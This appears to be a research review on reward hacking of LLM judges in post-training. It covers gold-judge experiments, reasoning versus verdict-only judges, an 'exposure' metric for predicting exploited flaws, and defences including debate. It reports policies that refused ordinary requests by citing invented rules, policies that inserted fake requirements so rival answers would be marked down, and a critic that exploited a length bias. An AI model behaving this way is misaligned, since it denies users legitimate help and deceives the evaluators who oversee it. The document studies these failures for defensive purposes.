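Fidelity remains the better predictor on all three benchmarks, but most of its lead disappears on HelpSteer3. The estimated correlation of 0.81 comes from six reward models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.98.

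Two of the six are R-Align models, which learned to match Gemini's reasons and trained the best policies. Among the other four, the link is weaker. For example, outcome-only training lowered the 14B model's fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy it trained averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 for the untrained model's policy.

### A gold judge for measuring hacking

To detect reward hacking, researchers need a standard that the policy is not trained on. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, create one artificially. They treat a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a gold judge whose scores are correct by definition. If a policy's reward keeps rising while its gold score falls, it is hacking the reward model. The experiment, carried out at Meta, has three steps:

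1. The gold judge reasons about each of about 164,000 responses and scores it from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learn to predict these scores. Score-only judges output nothing but a number. Reasoning judges first imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, then train with GRPO, where the reward falls with the square of the error.
3. Three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, train against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scores their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

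The policies trained with score-only judges hacked them severely. Most earned close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, but their gold scores peaked and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gold scores instead rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, ending very high.

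Liu and colleagues also varied how the judges learned. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and what happened to the policies it trained:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies, by gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | severe hacking |
| 14B, score only, with gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | similar hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | similar hacking |
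| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | similar hacking |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | more hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | better, but below long reasoning |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | late, steep rise |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | late, steep rise |

Agreement with the gold judge predicted these outcomes poorly. The score-only judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but its policies still hacked it. Writing out reasoning was not enough either, since policies also hacked the judges that learned to reason through GRPO alone. The judges whose policies reached high gold scores had all imitated the gold judge's long reasoning.

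The judge's size still limited the gains. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold score than those trained with its score-only counterpart, but later declined. Using the untrained Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge produced only small improvements.

### Did the answers get better?

The late rise in gold scores came from answers that misled the gold judge. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests by citing rules that did not exist, then added text presenting the refusal as correct.

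One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing an invented rule, and the gold judge gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The judge's instructions told it to check for manipulation, but it treated the rule as real and concluded that the answer contained none. Its critique would have seemed coherent to anyone who hadn't seen the answer.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 36.4% for a 70-billion-parameter model from the Llama family. It scored 39.1% on hard prompts. The policies trained from the other two base models scored lower on this benchmark.

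Training with a reward model that compares two answers produced an even more effective policy. This policy added requirements that the user had not stated but that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine and mark the other answer down. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. Training with this kind of reward model took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues tried it only on a small scale.

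Part of the earlier, slower rise may reflect real improvement, but nobody rated the answers. The published inspection also mainly covers the Llama policies, so the cause is less certain for the other two.

The strategy may have transferred because the judge learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Such a judge probably shares some of the gold judge's weaknesses, so an answer that misleads one will often mislead the other. The GRPO-only judges presumably had different weaknesses, and exploiting those did not raise the gold judge's scores. Liu and colleagues say their results suggest that supervising the reasoning process can be critical. If this explanation is right, though, a judge that imitates a stronger model's reasoning picks up its mistakes as well as its good judgment.

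The result also affects how far Arena-Hard scores can be trusted. Researchers used that benchmark to evaluate policies trained with RM-NLHF, rationale consistency and R-Align. Nothing suggests that those policies learned the same strategy, but only reading their answers could rule it out.

### A conflicting result in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion in October 2026. Each policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked the better one, and the policy learned from the pair through DPO. The gold judge was their 32B model of readers' votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories.

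The judges that reasoned first were more accurate, but those that gave only a verdict produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. The table shows how far the verdict-only judge's policy led at its peak, in Elo points (a rating scale used in chess).

| Policy | Judge | Lead of verdict-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
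| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points means the gold judge would prefer the verdict-only judge's policy about two times in three. The reasoning judges' policies also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60. The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, not how much a second training run might differ.

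Training a 4B reasoning judge for 300 steps instead of 250 made it three points more accurate, but the policy trained with it was weaker.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because in each, the policies with the highest gold scores came from judges of the same type as the gold judge. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that writes out its reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues used one that gives only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their gold judge and the verdict-only judges may share preferences that have little to do with human taste. Their reasoning judges also learned through GRPO alone, with no gold reasoning to imitate, as did the reasoning judges in the March study whose policies failed.

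A check with a different judge, Qwen3-235B, supports caution. That judge preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of 80 pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. Repetition in the stories is another reason for doubt. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line. People who read several of them might rate that policy much lower than the gold judge did.

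### Do larger judges train better policies?

Judge size mattered about as much as policy size in the creative-writing experiments. With a 4B policy and a 4B verdict-only judge, the peak gold rating was 1,488. Doubling the policy to 8B raised it to 1,736, and enlarging the judge to 14B instead raised it to 1,719. A developer could therefore get a similar gain from a larger judge without making the final product more expensive to run. Reasoning judges improved less consistently with size, and training with the 8B judge produced a slightly higher peak (1,507) than training with the 14B one (1,451).

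Larger policies may also exploit a judge sooner. With a 4B reasoning judge, gold ratings peaked around step 130 for the 8B policy, step 320 for the 4B policy, and near the end of the run for smaller ones. In contrast, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, trained with the same scalar reward model, peaked after drifting almost equally far from their starting copies. The two findings may be compatible, because a larger policy can drift the same distance in fewer steps. The 2022 result conflicted with other experiments at the same organisation.

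### What sets the pace of hacking?

Reward hacking is easier to measure in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The judges in these studies assess whether a single solution is correct, so the results may not carry over to reward models that judge preferences.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4B policy on grade-school problems, with rewards from a judge that had no reference answers. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. When the policy was instead rewarded for exactly matching the true answer, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's scores barely changed.

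*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) examined whether judge hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on how far that ability exceeds the policy's. The judges saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and replied yes or no without writing any reasoning. The experiment combined two small policies with eight judges in 12 pairings.

Wang measures how far a judge has been fooled by

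h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts at the start and F the share it accepts later. If F rises from 20% to 60%, h is 0.5, meaning that the judge has lost half of its initial ability to reject wrong answers.

In one planned comparison, h rose faster with the judge that was further ahead of its policy, which contradicts the idea that a larger gap slows the rise. A 3B judge was further ahead of a 0.5B policy than a 7B judge was of a 1.5B policy, yet h reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and 90 with the 7B judge. It eventually levelled off at about 0.82 with the 3B judge and 0.41 with the 7B judge.

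Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and the evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on depth. The judge's family also mattered a lot. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, h levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

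Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a policy that is more capable than its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested that setting and found that policies hacked a weaker judge faster. But weakening the judge also changes the gap in capability between judge and policy, so either the judge's weakness or the gap could explain their result.

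### Can an audit predict which flaws a policy will exploit?

A list of the mistakes a judge makes does not tell a developer which of them matter. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = (responses per training step) × (share of responses with the flaw) × (share of those the judge accepts).

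Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 4% of them have a certain flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy earns about six undeserved rewards per step. If a second flaw appears in only 0.3% of responses and the judge accepts 90% of those, the policy earns less than one. The audit predicts that the policy will exploit the first flaw, although the judge is worse at catching the second.

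The judges in this study compare a mathematical answer with a reference answer, so they are not preference judges. The flaws were 14 kinds of empty answer, such as an unsupported claim to be correct. The policy produced them naturally in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its earlier training data in controlled amounts.

A policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the flaw with the highest exposure came first. How often the judge accepted each flaw would, on its own, have predicted six of the 12, and how often the policy produced each flaw would have predicted two. In six further runs, the researchers chose two flaws for which exposure disagreed with one of these simpler measures, and recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

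Policies were also more likely to exploit a flaw when the problems were hard. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problems, the policy exploited a flaw on the hard set but not the easy one, and the reverse never happened. On a hard problem, an accepted empty answer is often one of the few in its GRPO group that earn any reward, so training reinforces it more strongly.

Exposure predicts the first flaw a policy exploits, but a flaw that the judge accepts more often can take over later. The method was tested on only one 1.5B policy and a fixed list of known flaws. Such an audit would probably have missed the invented rules that misled gpt-oss-120b, because that strategy became common only after hundreds of steps and nobody had listed it. Researchers studying preference judges would first have to identify which flaws to look for.

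### Which defences have worked?

Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting copy, but the policy hacked their 14B score-only judge every time. In the story-writing experiments, the peak gold rating stayed below 400 with the strongest penalty (β = 0.1) and rose above 1,100 with the weakest (β = 0.002).

Warning the judge didn't work either. The gold judge's instructions already mentioned manipulated answers, and Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target the strategy they had found, but the judge still accepted answers that used it.

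A stronger judge reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with a model checking each answer against a list of criteria. When the checker was the inexpensive GPT-4o mini, rewards rose sharply, while scores from a panel of stronger judges improved much less and then levelled off. Using GPT-OSS-120B as the checker narrowed the gap, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that this checker newly marked as met.

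Fixing individual flaws can work if someone notices them. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a policy for proposing research ideas learned to submit answers with no content. The judge could see a reference abstract, filled in the missing idea and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then climbed to almost 1 by the eleventh. The researchers found the problem by reading highly rewarded answers and changed the judge. But in two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that a policy had exploited first, the policy exploited another one only 10 to 20 steps later than before.

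Training the reward model on adversarial examples is a more general approach. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with such reward models drifted less from the models they started from and did better in comparisons judged by a language model. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on ordinary test data than the standard reward model, but it trained a better policy. These policies could in principle have learned to mislead the judge, as the Llama policies did with GPT-4.1.

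The best-measured defence gives the judge a critique from an opponent. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both a solver, which answers a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker, fixed judge reads both texts and decides whether the final answer is correct, without seeing the true answer. The critic gets whatever reward the solver doesn't.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
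|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critique closed about 45% of the gap to training with true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas without a critique it fell as the policy learned to fool the judge. In practice, this stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when to stop training. Part of the stability may come from slower learning, because debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

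The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every case by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this. The researchers warn that such limits can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.
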